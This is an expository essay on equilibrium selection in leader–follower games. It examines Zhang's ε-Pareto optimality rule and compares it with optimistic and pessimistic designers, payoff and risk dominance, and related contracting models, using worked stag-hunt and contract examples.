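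By the same argument, every near-equilibrium is either ε-Pareto optimal or worse for every follower than one that is. Only one follower's payoffs need to be bounded above, because every follower gains at every move.

The margin also suits the followers that ε-equilibria describe. If a follower won't change its action alone for a gain smaller than ε, it would be strange to assume that all of them would change their actions together for gains that small.

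### Ties

The margin has a side effect when one follower is indifferent between two equilibria. In the following game, both profiles in which the followers' actions match are equilibria.

| | Follower 2 takes A | Follower 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower 1 takes A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Follower 1 takes B** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

The equilibrium with payoffs (1, 5) dominates the one with payoffs (1, 1) in the ordinary sense, because follower 2 gains 4 and follower 1 loses nothing. But follower 1 never gets more than 1 in this game, so no profile gives it ε more than it gets at (1, 1). The equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1) is therefore ε-Pareto optimal for every ε > 0.

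In the limit, the rule thus requires weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other equilibrium is strictly better for every follower. Ordinary Pareto optimality is stronger and requires that no other equilibrium makes some followers better off without making any worse off.

This matters if the designer prefers the equilibrium worth (1, 1), because the rule then lets it count on that equilibrium. Yet follower 2 has a strong reason to ask for the other one, and follower 1, though it has no reason to push for the change, has no reason to resist it. The prediction that the followers will play the first equilibrium is also fragile. If the second were worth 1.001 to follower 1, the first would drop out as soon as ε fell to 0.001.

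A stricter test would discard a near-equilibrium if another gave at least one follower ε more and no follower less. If payoffs are bounded, this test would also always leave at least one near-equilibrium, because each move from a discarded one to a better one would raise the followers' total payoff by at least ε. But it would be just as fragile, since it would discard payoffs of (1, 1) when the alternative is (1, 5) and keep them when the alternative is (0.999, 5).

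In a game with finitely many actions and no randomisation, the ε-Pareto optimal profiles are the weakly Pareto optimal equilibria for all sufficiently small ε. Once ε is smaller than the smallest positive gain that any follower could make by deviating alone from any profile, the ε-equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. Once ε is also no larger than the smallest positive difference between a follower's payoffs at two equilibria, "at least ε more" means the same as "more".

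If followers can randomise, each has infinitely many strategies and this argument fails. In a finite game, the designer's value still has a limit as ε shrinks, because it can switch between rising and falling only finitely many times. This follows from the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, since finitely many polynomial inequalities define both the near-equilibria and the comparison between them.

### When the limit does not exist

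The set of ε-equilibria never grows as ε gets smaller. For a given policy, the designer's worst payoff over that set therefore never falls and its best payoff never rises, so both have limits when payoffs are bounded. Li and colleagues rely on this when they define the value of a designer who plans for the worst.

The sets of ε-Pareto optimal profiles are not nested in this way. Lowering ε leaves fewer near-equilibria that can rule out a given profile, but it also reduces the margin by which they have to beat it. In the three-action game, the equilibria with payoffs (1, 2) and (3, 1) are not ε-Pareto optimal at ε = 2 but are at ε = 1.5.

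These changes eventually stop in a finite game but can go on forever in an infinite one. For example, two followers each choose a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and follower 1 can also choose an extra action, m.

| Follower 1's action | Follower 2's action | Follower 1's payoff | Follower 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k$, at least 1 | The same $k$ | $2 \cdot 4^{-k}$ | $2 \cdot 4^{-k}$ |
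| m | $k$, at least 1 | $3 \cdot 4^{-k}$ | −1 |
| m | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Any other combination | | −1 | −1 |

The designer gets 1 if both followers choose 0 and nothing otherwise.

If both followers choose 0, either one would get −1 by switching alone, so this is an exact equilibrium. If both choose the same $k$ of at least 1, follower 1 can gain $4^{-k}$ by switching to m, and no other switch helps anyone. This profile is an ε-equilibrium whenever ε is at least $4^{-k}$, but it is never an exact one. In every other profile, some follower gets −1 and could get at least 0 by switching, so there are no other ε-equilibria when ε is below 1.

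The profile (0, 0) drops out if some matching pair is an ε-equilibrium and also pays each follower at least ε. This requires a $k$ with

$$4^{-k} \ \le\ \varepsilon \ \le\ 2 \cdot 4^{-k}.$$

Such a $k$ exists only for some values of ε. If ε lies strictly between $2 \cdot 4^{-k}$ and $4 \cdot 4^{-k}$, the payoff from matching on $k$ is too small to rule out (0, 0), and matching on $k - 1$ is not an ε-equilibrium.

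| ε | Best-paying match that is an ε-equilibrium | Payoff to each follower | Does (0, 0) survive? | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $k = 2$ | 0.125 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.1 | $k = 2$ | 0.125 | No | 0 |
| 0.05 | $k = 3$ | 0.031 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.02 | $k = 3$ | 0.031 | No | 0 |
| 0.01 | $k = 4$ | 0.008 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.005 | $k = 4$ | 0.008 | No | 0 |

The designer's value keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as ε shrinks, so it has no limit. But the followers' payoffs converge to 0, because every ε-equilibrium gives each follower between 0 and 2ε. The set value is the single point (0, 0).

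The designer's value alternates because ε determines both which profiles are near-equilibria and how much better an alternative has to be. These roles can be separated by using a different margin, δ, for the second. If δ stays fixed while ε goes to zero, the matches that remain eventually have payoffs below δ, so (0, 0) survives and the designer's value is 1. If ε stays fixed while δ goes to zero, some match eventually eliminates (0, 0) and the value is 0. When a single ε plays both roles, the two margins shrink together and the value keeps switching between 0 and 1.

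Zhang writes the designer's value as a limit, which assumes the limit exists. One remedy is to use the lower limit, the smallest number the value keeps coming close to as ε shrinks. In this example it is 0. A more optimistic designer could use the upper limit, which is 1.

The example is artificial, and nothing like it can happen in a finite game. But the continuous-time models that Zhang and others study are not finite, so anyone who applies the rule to them needs to show that the limit exists or choose one of these substitutes.

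### Other approximate notions of Pareto optimality

Approximate Pareto optimality was studied in vector optimisation before it was used to select equilibria. In vector optimisation, a single decision-maker chooses from a fixed set of options using several criteria, such as cost and weight. Huong (2024), in *Approximate Solutions in Linear Fractional Vector Optimization*, traces the idea to a concept of Kutateladze's, which Loridan used to define an ε-efficient solution. *Nonlinear Separation Theorems for Co-Radiant Sets and Optimality Conditions* (2025) cites White's *Epsilon efficiency* among many other works on approximate solutions.

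An option is ε-efficient if no other option is better by at least ε on every criterion and by more than ε on at least one. The margin ε can differ between criteria. Kutateladze (2008) gives essentially the same definition in *Nonstandard Models and Optimization* and calls such an option "ε-Pareto optimal", the term Zhang uses.

Huong gives an example in which no option is efficient but approximate solutions exist. The decision-maker wants to minimize two numbers. The first can't go below 0, but the second can fall without limit. None of the options is efficient because another option always has the same first number and a lower second one. Options whose first number is 0 are weakly efficient, since no other option lowers both numbers, although Huong states that no option is weakly efficient.

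No option is efficient, but for any positive margin on the first number, every option whose first number is below that margin is ε-efficient, because beating it by the margin would require a first number below 0. The existence argument above used the same reasoning, with a bound on one follower's payoffs being enough.

Zhang's test differs from ε-efficiency in two ways. The smaller difference is that an alternative better than a profile by exactly ε on every count rules out that profile under Zhang's definition but not under ε-efficiency.

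This can matter in the prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, where mutual defection gives each player 2. If each player cooperates with a small probability $p$, each expects $2 + p$ and could gain another $p$ by defecting for certain. Cooperating with probability ε is therefore an ε-equilibrium, and it gives both players ε more than mutual defection. No other ε-equilibrium gives both of them that much. So Zhang's test rules out mutual defection, the game's only exact equilibrium, while ε-efficiency would keep it. The difference disappears as ε goes to zero, because all the ε-equilibria approach mutual defection.

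The larger difference is that the options in vector optimisation don't depend on ε. Lowering ε can then only remove ε-efficient options, so the sets are nested. In Zhang's definition the options are the ε-equilibria, which change with ε, and this makes the alternation in the previous example possible.

*MESOB* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar term for a different idea. It studies how a service could recommend bids to a very large number of advertisers competing in online auctions, with the aim of achieving high social welfare and low exploitability. Exploitability is the average amount an advertiser could gain by switching to its best alternative while all the others keep their behaviour unchanged. It is zero exactly when the advertisers' behaviour is an equilibrium.

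A pattern of behaviour is (ε₁, ε₂)-Pareto efficient if no other pattern raises welfare by at least ε₁ and lowers exploitability by at least ε₂, with at least one of these changes larger than its margin. The followers' individual payoffs don't enter the comparison, and the pattern doesn't have to be close to an equilibrium.

The prisoner's dilemma again shows the difference. If everyone cooperates with probability $p$, the average payoff is $2 + p$ and exploitability is $p$. More cooperation raises both, so if welfare is measured by average payoff, every $p$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto efficient in this sense, even with both margins at zero. Zhang's definition excludes any $p$ above ε.

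## The selection rule and a worked example

Write $\mathcal{E}^{P}_{\varepsilon}(\pi)$ for the followers' ε-Pareto optimal equilibria under policy π, the near-equilibria that no other near-equilibrium beats by ε or more for every follower. Zhang defines the value of a policy, and then the value of the designer's whole problem, as

$$V(\pi) \;=\; \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \sup_{a \in \mathcal{E}^{P}_{\varepsilon}(\pi)} J_P(\pi, a), \qquad\qquad V \;=\; \sup_{\pi}\, V(\pi).$$

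For each policy and a given ε, the designer lists the followers' near-equilibria, removes those that fail the Pareto test, and records its own best payoff among the rest. It repeats this for smaller and smaller ε. The limit of these payoffs is the policy's value, and the designer chooses the policy with the highest value.

The outer supremum represents the designer's choice of policy, while the inner one represents a forecast of the $a$ that the followers will choose. Zhang offers this forecast as one possibility that seems reasonable in practice and acknowledges that there are others.

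### The order of the three values

The value under the rule lies between the pessimistic and the optimistic value. The ε-Pareto optimal equilibria are some of the near-equilibria, so the designer's best payoff among them can't exceed its best payoff among all near-equilibria. It also can't fall below its worst payoff among all of them:

$$\inf_{a \in \mathcal{E}_{\varepsilon}(\pi)} J_P(\pi,a) \ \le\ \sup_{a \in \mathcal{E}^{P}_{\varepsilon}(\pi)} J_P(\pi,a) \ \le\ \sup_{a \in \mathcal{E}_{\varepsilon}(\pi)} J_P(\pi,a).$$

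Both inequalities still hold when ε goes to zero and the designer then takes the best policy, so $\underline{V} \le V \le \overline{V}$. The first inequality requires that at least one ε-Pareto optimal equilibrium exists, which is true if near-equilibria exist and at least one follower's payoffs have an upper bound. If the limit in Zhang's formula does not exist, the lower and upper limits both lie in this range.

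The rule can give the same value as pessimism. In Li and colleagues' example, where the designer loses whatever the followers gain, the equilibrium the rule selects is worth −6 to the designer under policy 0 and −200 under policy 1. A designer who follows the rule therefore chooses policy 0 and expects −6, as a pessimist does.

Adding an equilibrium to the followers' game can never lower a policy's optimistic value or raise its pessimistic value. Under the Pareto rule, the policy's value can rise if the new equilibrium is Pareto-optimal and better for the designer than the one previously selected. It can fall if the new equilibrium dominates the previously selected one.

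### Three policies for one stag hunt

Suppose a trader buys, at fixed prices, whatever the two hunters bring home. Before the hunt, the trader chooses what to build. Policy A is a smokehouse for venison, policy B is a workshop for hare fur, and policy C is a general store. The choice affects the trader's profit but not the hunters' payoffs, which are still 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare.

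| Policy | Trader's payoff if both hunt stag | Trader's payoff if both hunt hare | Optimistic value | Value under the Pareto rule | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

For any ε below 3, the only near-equilibria are the two exact equilibria. Hunting stag gives each hunter 1 more than hunting hare, so hare fails the test as soon as ε is 1 or less, and only stag remains. The value under the rule is therefore the trader's payoff at stag. (With ε fixed at 2, both equilibria would pass, and the trader would count on 10 from policy B.)

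An optimistic trader chooses B and expects 10. A trader who uses the Pareto rule chooses A and expects 8. A pessimistic trader chooses C and expects at least 3. Here is what each of them gets:

| Trader | Policy | Payoff if the hunters go after stag | Payoff if they go after hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | B | 1 | 10 |
| **Pareto rule** | A | 8 | 0 |
| **Pessimistic** | C | 4 | 3 |

If the hunters go after stag, the optimist gets 1 instead of the 10 it expected. If they go after hare, the trader who uses the Pareto rule gets nothing instead of 8, which is the lowest payoff of any policy in either equilibrium. The trader gets 8 only if the hunters go after stag as predicted, while the pessimist is guaranteed 3 as long as they play one of the two equilibria.

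A trader who can put a probability $p$ on stag does not need any of the three formulas. Policy A is then worth $8p$, B is worth $10 - 9p$ and C is worth $3 + p$. A is best if $p$ is above 10/17, or about 59%, B is best below that, and C is never best. The Pareto rule amounts to setting $p$ to 1 and so picks A, though A does not require that much certainty. If the trader expects the hunters to prefer hare because it is safer, B is the right choice.

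The hunters face the same game under all three policies, yet the optimist assumes that they hunt stag if the trader builds a smokehouse and hare if the trader builds a fur workshop. The pessimist assumes the reverse. Neither forecast follows from the hunters' preferences. The Pareto rule predicts stag under every policy. I think this consistency is the best reason to prefer it to the optimistic formula in cases like this, though a pessimist can reply that choosing C is a precaution and doesn't require believing the pessimistic forecast.

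Without stags in the forest, the hunters would go after hare, and the trader would build the workshop and earn 10. Once stags arrive, a trader who uses the rule expects 8, while an optimist would still expect 10. The designer's value under the rule falls because the hunters have gained a better equilibrium, even though the old one still exists.

The rule can also imply that an employer should not offer a contract. In Glover's example with two division managers, a bonus of 10 for succeeding alone makes it an equilibrium for both to work, but the managers prefer the equilibrium in which both shirk. Suppose each success is worth 8 to the employer. If both managers work, the employer expects 1.4 successes, pays 2 in bonuses and keeps 9.2. If both shirk, it expects one success, still pays 2 and keeps 6. With no bonus, the managers shirk and the employer keeps 8.

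An optimistic employer therefore offers the bonus of 10. An employer who uses the Pareto rule expects shirking under any bonus up to 20, so it compares paying nothing with paying slightly more than 20. The larger bonus would make working the only equilibrium but leave the employer just under 7.2, so it pays nothing. A success must be worth more than 5 for the optimist to want both managers to work, and more than 10 for an employer who uses the rule.

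### When the rule changes nothing

If the designer maximises a weighted sum of the followers' payoffs, with positive weights, its favourite equilibrium is Pareto optimal among equilibria. Zhang shows this for exact equilibria, and a similar argument works with a margin. Let the weights add up to 1, and let $S$ be the least upper bound of the weighted sums over all near-equilibria. Take a near-equilibrium whose sum is less than ε below $S$. Another near-equilibrium that gave every follower at least ε more would have a sum above $S$, which is impossible. So the near-equilibria that such a designer likes best all pass the test, and the designer's optimistic value equals its value under the rule.

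When the designer makes payments, the followers count them but Zhang's mediator does not, so they can rank the equilibria differently. If the mediator promises each hunter 2 for hunting hare together, the rule predicts hare. The mediator still values stag more, but with these payments stag is not Pareto-optimal for the hunters.

Zhang remarks that counting the payments or leaving them out makes little difference when they are small. In a finite game where the mediator can only add rewards, the difference disappears if it chooses its policy well. The mediator can pick the policy and equilibrium that together give it the highest weighted sum it can reach, then cancel every promise except the one attached to that equilibrium. No follower gains more from deviating than before, so it is still an equilibrium. If another equilibrium under the trimmed policy were better for every follower, it would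 also have a higher weighted sum, and the mediator would have picked it instead. Zhang also trims promises this way to prove that a mediator who sees only the players' payoffs can do as well with rewards as one who also sees their actions.

The same holds for a designer who takes a fixed share of the followers' total earnings, like the landowner with a 10% share of the catch. The landowner earns more when the hunters earn more in total, and so also prefers the stag equilibrium.

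The rule also changes nothing when there is only one follower. None of that follower's near-optimal actions is meaningfully better for it than another, so the formula reduces to the usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the designer's favour.

In these cases the designer and the followers have compatible interests, or the follower is indifferent. But the rule also removes nothing when the followers' interests are directly opposed. If two followers compete for a fixed prize, one can gain only if the other loses, so no equilibrium is better for both than another. Every equilibrium is therefore Pareto-optimal, and the rule gives a designer with its own interests the same result as the optimistic formula.

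### Followers who disagree

The battle of the sexes is the simplest game in which the followers prefer different equilibria. In this version, the followers are two firms choosing between technical standards X and Y. Both want to use the same standard, but firm 1 prefers X and firm 2 prefers Y.

| | Firm 2 adopts X | Firm 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

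Both matching pairs are equilibria, and neither dominates the other. Suppose a government can fund a laboratory that tests only X equipment, which is worth 10 to the government if the firms adopt X and nothing if they adopt Y. It can instead fund a general laboratory that is worth 6 in either case. Under the Pareto rule, the government expects the firms to adopt X if it funds the X laboratory, so it funds that one and expects 10. An optimist does the same. If the specialised laboratory tested only Y equipment, the government would expect the firms to adopt Y, even though their own payoffs would be the same.

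The optimistic formula had this same oddity in the stag hunt. The Pareto rule avoids it only when the followers agree on which equilibrium is best. When they disagree, the choice falls to the designer, who isn't a player in their game.

Zhang's own three-action game has the same feature. Its equilibria give the players payoffs of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The mediator prefers the first equilibrium if it puts a weight of less than 1/3 on player 1's payoff, and the second if the weight is more than 1/3. The players do not care about the weights, as Zhang points out, but the equilibrium that the rule predicts depends on them.

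An announcement by the designer may well determine which equilibrium the firms play, for the reasons Zhang gives in defence of official recommendations. But firm 2 can also make an announcement or, before firm 1 has decided, buy machinery that works only with Y. The forecast is most plausible when only the designer can address all the followers publicly and no follower can commit first. Otherwise the government should fund the X laboratory only if it thinks X is more than 60% likely.

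If the firms can randomise, there is a third equilibrium, in which each firm adopts its preferred standard with probability 2/3. Their choices then differ with probability 5/9, and each firm's expected payoff is only 2/3. Both firms do better in either of the other equilibria, so the rule excludes this one. But it is the only equilibrium that treats the two firms alike, so it may be a plausible prediction for firms that have no shared history and have heard no announcement. If the firms played it, the X laboratory would be worth about 2.2 to the government, not 10.

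An equilibrium stays eligible if even one follower prefers it to the alternatives, and a designer who can make payments can exploit this. Suppose that under policy B the trader also promises hunter 1 a payment of 1.01 if both hunt hare. Hare is then worth 4.01 to hunter 1 and 3 to hunter 2, while stag is still worth 4 to each. Hunter 1 slightly prefers hare, so hare remains Pareto-optimal, and the trader expects 10 − 1.01 = 8.99, which is more than the 8 it expects from policy A.

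If the trader had to win over both hunters, it would pay 2.02 and keep 7.98, and A would be better. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether paying one follower is enough. I think the weakest part of the rule is that, even with a thousand followers, it would let the designer pay only one and assume that the other 999 go along.

### Other ways to choose among the equilibria

Economists and mathematicians have proposed several rules close to Zhang's. The table shows what four of them predict in three games from earlier sections.

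| Assumption about the followers | Stag hunt | Zhang's three-action game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| They play the designer's favourite Pareto-optimal equilibrium | Both hunt stag | (1, 2) or (3, 1), whichever the designer likes more | Both defect |
| They play the designer's least favourite Pareto-optimal equilibrium | Both hunt stag | (1, 2) or (3, 1), whichever the designer likes less | Both defect |
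| They play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff | Both hunt stag | (3, 1) | Both defect |
| They choose the outcome with the highest average payoff, equilibrium or not | Both hunt stag | (100, 100) | Both cooperate |

The second assumption is that the followers play the designer's least favourite of the equilibria that pass Zhang's test. The formula is the same except that the inner supremum becomes an infimum. The trader would still choose A, because only stag passes the test, but the government would build the general laboratory.

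Ashwin Kambhampati uses this version as a check in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*. He argues that agents whose pay depends on one another's results have a reason to discuss what they will do, even if they can't make binding promises, and that after such a discussion they are unlikely to play an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another.

In his setting, a manager knows some of what two agents can do, but not everything. With the numbers from one of his illustrations, a success is worth 1 to the manager, and an agent who works succeeds for certain at a cost of 1/4. An agent may also be able to shirk at no cost and succeed with a probability $s$ that the manager doesn't know. The manager compares paying each agent 1/2 for its own success with paying each agent 1/2 only if both succeed. If $s$ is 0.4, the second contract creates this game:

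| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.05, 0.20 |
| **Agent 1 shirks** | 0.20, −0.05 | 0.08, 0.08 |

This is a stag hunt in which the manager and the agents prefer the same equilibrium. The manager keeps 0.50 per agent if both work and 0.32 if both shirk. Kambhampati shows that this agreement holds generally for contracts that reward an agent's success more when the other also succeeds and pay nothing for failure. Under these contracts, the equilibrium with the most productive actions is the only Pareto-efficient one, so it doesn't matter whether the manager assumes the best or the worst of the Pareto-efficient equilibria.

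Which contract is better depends on whether the manager excludes dominated equilibria. If the agents play a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, the worst case for the manager is a value of $s$ just above 1/2, where shirking becomes the only equilibrium under either contract. The manager then keeps about 0.25 per agent if it pays for individual success and about 0.375 if it pays for joint success, because the joint contract pays out less often when the agents shirk. So the joint contract is better. But if the manager also allows for dominated equilibria, the worst case for the joint contract is $s = 0$, where both agents shirking is an equilibrium that leaves the manager with nothing. Individual pay still guarantees 0.25, so it is now better.

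Kambhampati proves that under the cautious version of the Pareto assumption, the best contract for the uncertain manager in his model is still nonlinear and still makes each agent's pay depend on the other's result. He also cites a remark by Winter (2004) about a manager who knows what the agents can do. Such a manager may have to pay identical agents differently if the desired behaviour must be the only equilibrium. If the manager instead assumes that the agents play a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, there is always an optimal contract that treats them alike and pays each for their own results.

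*Contracting theory with competitive interacting Agents* (Elie and Possamaï, 2016) studies a principal whose agents care about how their projects do compared with their colleagues'. The paper assumes that the agents have agreed in advance on a common ranking of payoffs, for example by total utility, and play the equilibrium that ranks highest. The principal's preference matters only if the agents are indifferent between several equilibria.

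An equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff is Pareto optimal among equilibria. So under any given policy, the designer can't expect more when the players choose such an equilibrium than it would under Zhang's rule, and it can expect much less. If the designer gets 10 at the equilibrium worth (1, 2) to the players in the three-action game and nothing at the one worth (3, 1), it expects 10 under Zhang's rule and nothing if the players maximise their total.

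This assumption removes the designer's power to choose between the followers, but it requires knowing how their payoff units compare. If we measure player 2's payoffs in units a third as large, the two equilibria become (1, 6) and (3, 3). The first now has the larger total, although neither player's preferences have changed. The set of equilibria and the Pareto comparisons don't depend on the units. A total makes sense if the payoffs are money and the followers can compensate one another. Without compensation, it's unclear why player 2 would agree to a convention that gives it 1, in the original units, when it could have 2.

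*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* replaces the ranking with a fixed function φ of the followers' actions and selects the equilibrium that minimizes φ. The leader steers the followers to this equilibrium by adding a small incentive based on φ to their game and gradually reducing it to zero, so the selection is not a forecast.

The paper's objection to optimistic and pessimistic formulas also applies to Zhang's rule. These formulas suit a leader who can work out the followers' responses in advance, but a leader who learns by trying policies and watching the results has to react to the equilibrium the followers actually play. In the paper's two-follower example, the leader finds the optimal decision when it accounts for how the selected equilibrium shifts with its own decision, but settles on a suboptimal one when it ignores that shift.

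The method requires the followers' equilibria to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. It also requires φ to be strongly convex, so that φ has a single lowest point in that set. An incentive that shrinks to zero is then enough to move the followers to that point, because they lose nothing by moving between equilibria. In the stag hunt, however, the equilibria are isolated, and a hunter who switches from hare to stag alone loses 3, so such an incentive can't move the hunters from hare to stag.

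Djete (2024), in *Three connected problems*, assumes that the agents cooperate fully and choose a joint action that maximises their average payoff. He calls the result a Pareto equilibrium, but it need not be a Nash equilibrium, since a single agent might gain by deviating. If several joint actions are equally good for the agents, the principal picks one and suggests it to them.

The designer's payoff under this assumption can fall outside the range between the pessimistic and optimistic values, because both are calculated on the assumption that the followers play an equilibrium. In Glover's example, a bonus slightly above 20 for succeeding alone puts the managers in a prisoner's dilemma, so managers who cooperate with each other will shirk, which hurts the designer.

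To make cooperating managers work, the employer has to reward joint success, which has a probability of 0.6 if both work and 0.4 if both shirk. A bonus of 5 each is just enough, since each manager then expects 2 whether both work or both shirk. The expected wage bill is 6, compared with 4 for the bonus of 20. The employer has to know whether the managers will cooperate, because the bonus of 5 fails if they don't. A manager who shirks while the other works expects 2.5, more than the 2 from working.

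Mastrolia (2017), in *Moral hazard in welfare economics*, sustains this kind of cooperation by introducing a third-party planner who imposes a Pareto optimum on the agents. The planner could be a mediator inside a firm or a government that passes labour laws. Mastrolia argues that a Pareto optimum generally has to be imposed because rational agents left to themselves will end up at a Nash equilibrium. He finds that the principal sometimes benefits from the planner's intervention.

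Even an imposed Pareto optimum may leave someone badly off. In Mastrolia's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners get 0 if they keep silent and −5 if they denounce each other. If only one denounces the other, the denouncer gets 1 and the other gets −10. This outcome is also Pareto optimal among all outcomes, since any change would hurt the prisoner who gets 1.

A stricter assumption is that the followers play a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of followers can all gain by deviating together. This would handle the example in which the designer pays only one of a thousand followers, because the other 999 could deviate together if that made them all better off. But many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation, and either player gains by defecting alone from mutual cooperation.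 *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017) developed algorithms for the optimistic and pessimistic cases but left the strong Nash case for future work.

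## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The Pareto rule compares equilibria by the players' payoffs when everyone plays them. A hunter choosing alone also has to consider what happens if the other hunter does something else. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included both considerations in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), as payoff dominance and risk dominance. In the stag hunt, the two criteria select different equilibria.

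### Two criteria and their order

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that picks exactly one equilibrium in every game. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains that they also wanted the choice to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on its setting or history. On this view, a designer's recommendation makes no difference, and players in identical positions must be treated identically.

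One equilibrium payoff-dominates another when every follower prefers it, as both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium to the hare equilibrium. In a finite game without randomisation, if one equilibrium payoff-dominates all the others, Zhang's rule leaves only that one, so the designer's preferences don't affect the forecast.

Often no equilibrium is payoff dominant. In the game of the two technical standards, for example, each firm prefers a different equilibrium, so payoff dominance can't decide between them, and both are Pareto optimal. Any finite set of equilibria contains at least one that is Pareto optimal among them, but it may not contain one that everybody likes best. Zhang's rule uses the designer's preference to choose among the Pareto-optimal equilibria.

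Harsanyi and Selten's theory treats the two firms alike, so it predicts the equilibrium in which both randomise, which Zhang's rule excludes. In that equilibrium, a government that funds the laboratory for X equipment would expect a payoff of about 2.2 instead of 10.

Where the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, arguing that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. Van Damme finds their arguments unconvincing, and notes that they concede as much in the postscript to their book, after discussing an objection by Robert Aumann. Aumann's objection uses a slightly different stag hunt, in which hunting hare yields 2 if the other hunter also hunts hare, but 3 if the other hunts stag. Each hunter is therefore better off if the other hunts stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so he will always promise to hunt stag, and the other hunter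 learns nothing from the promise.

Harsanyi and Selten concluded that players can't be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium "unless, from the very beginning, payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept". A theorist has to assume payoff dominance because rational players won't necessarily reach that equilibrium by talking to each other.

Harsanyi later changed his mind. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for every Nash equilibrium and selects the one with the highest probability. According to van Damme, Harsanyi now considers all the equilibria together to find the least risky one, without comparing their payoffs.

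### Measuring the risk

Risk dominance is easy to check in a two-player game with two actions per player and two equilibria in which each player would lose by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating risk-dominates the other.

| | Follower 1's loss from deviating | Follower 2's loss from deviating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
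| **Both hunt hare** | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 9 |

Hare therefore risk-dominates stag. The losses also determine how confident a hunter must be that the other will make the same choice. If the other hunts stag with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $4q$ from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is a best response only if $q$ is at least 3/4, while hare is a best response if the other hunter is at least 1/4 likely to choose hare.

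Van Damme gives a geometric version of the test. Each axis of a unit square shows the probability that one hunter assigns to the other hunting stag. Both hunters prefer stag at the points in a corner that covers 1/16 of the square, and both prefer hare in a region that covers 9/16. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger region.

Comparing products has an advantage over comparing sums of the followers' payoffs, because the result doesn't depend on the units. In Zhang's three-action game, the equilibrium payoffs are (1, 2) and (3, 1). A player who expects the other to aim for one of these equilibria never wants to play action 0, so we can drop it and compare the products, which are 2 and 3. The equilibrium with payoffs (3, 1) is therefore risk-dominant. If we measure player 2's payoffs in units a third as large, the products become 6 and 9, so the same equilibrium is risk-dominant,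 but the other equilibrium now has the higher total. In the game of the two standards, both products are 2, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the test from axioms. One axiom requires two games with the same best replies to have the same risk-dominant equilibrium. Payoff dominance violates this axiom. Suppose each hunter receives an extra 2 whenever the other hunts hare. Neither hunter can affect his own bonus, so the deviation losses are still 1 and 3 and hare is still risk-dominant. But hunting hare together now gives each hunter 5, which is more than they get from hunting stag together. The Pareto rule's prediction therefore changes from stag to hare, even though each hunter faces the same decision problem as before.

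Whether this counts against the Pareto rule depends on how followers think. The bonus matters if they consider which equilibrium they would like to reach together, but not if each considers only what to do given the other's likely action.

### What the criterion forecasts for a designer

The trader in the earlier example chooses between a smokehouse for venison (A), a workshop for hare fur (B) and a general store (C). None of these choices changes the hunters' payoffs, so risk dominance predicts that they will hunt hare under all three.

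| Policy | Trader's value if it assumes the Pareto rule | Trader's value if it assumes risk dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 10 |
| **C** | 4 | 3 |

A trader who relies on risk dominance builds the fur workshop and expects 10, whereas the Pareto rule's forecast for the same policy was 1. The optimistic trader also builds the fur workshop and expects 10, but the risk-dominance forecast, unlike the optimistic one, doesn't depend on what the trader builds.

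The criterion can also predict a better outcome for the designer than the Pareto rule does. In Glover's contract, a bonus between 10 and 20 for succeeding alone gives the two managers two equilibria, one in which both work and one in which both shirk. The Pareto rule selects the one in which both shirk.

With a bonus of $b$, a manager who deviates loses $0.1b - 1$ when both work and $1 - 0.05b$ when both shirk. The first loss is larger when $b$ exceeds 13.33, so working is risk-dominant above that level. If each success is worth 8 and the bonus is just above 13.33, the employer keeps about 8.5 when both managers work, compared with 8 when it offers no bonus. If both shirk despite the bonus, the employer keeps only about 5.3.

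### First derivation: small private errors about payoffs

One reason to take the product test seriously, though it may look arbitrary, is that it emerges from a model in which nobody uses it. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) study what they call a global game, in which nature draws the game at random from a class of games and each player observes it with a small error. For games with two players and two actions, they show that the players must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish.

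Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the argument with two investors. After a change of units, their example is a stag hunt in which the value of a hare is uncertain. Stag is still worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who hunts it alone. A hare is worth $x$ to whoever hunts it, and every value of $x$ is equally likely beforehand. Each hunter privately observes $x$ plus an independent random error.

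If a hunter's reading is above 4, he expects more from hare than he could get from stag, so he hunts hare. If his reading is below 0, he hunts stag, because even a failed stag hunt is better than hunting hare.

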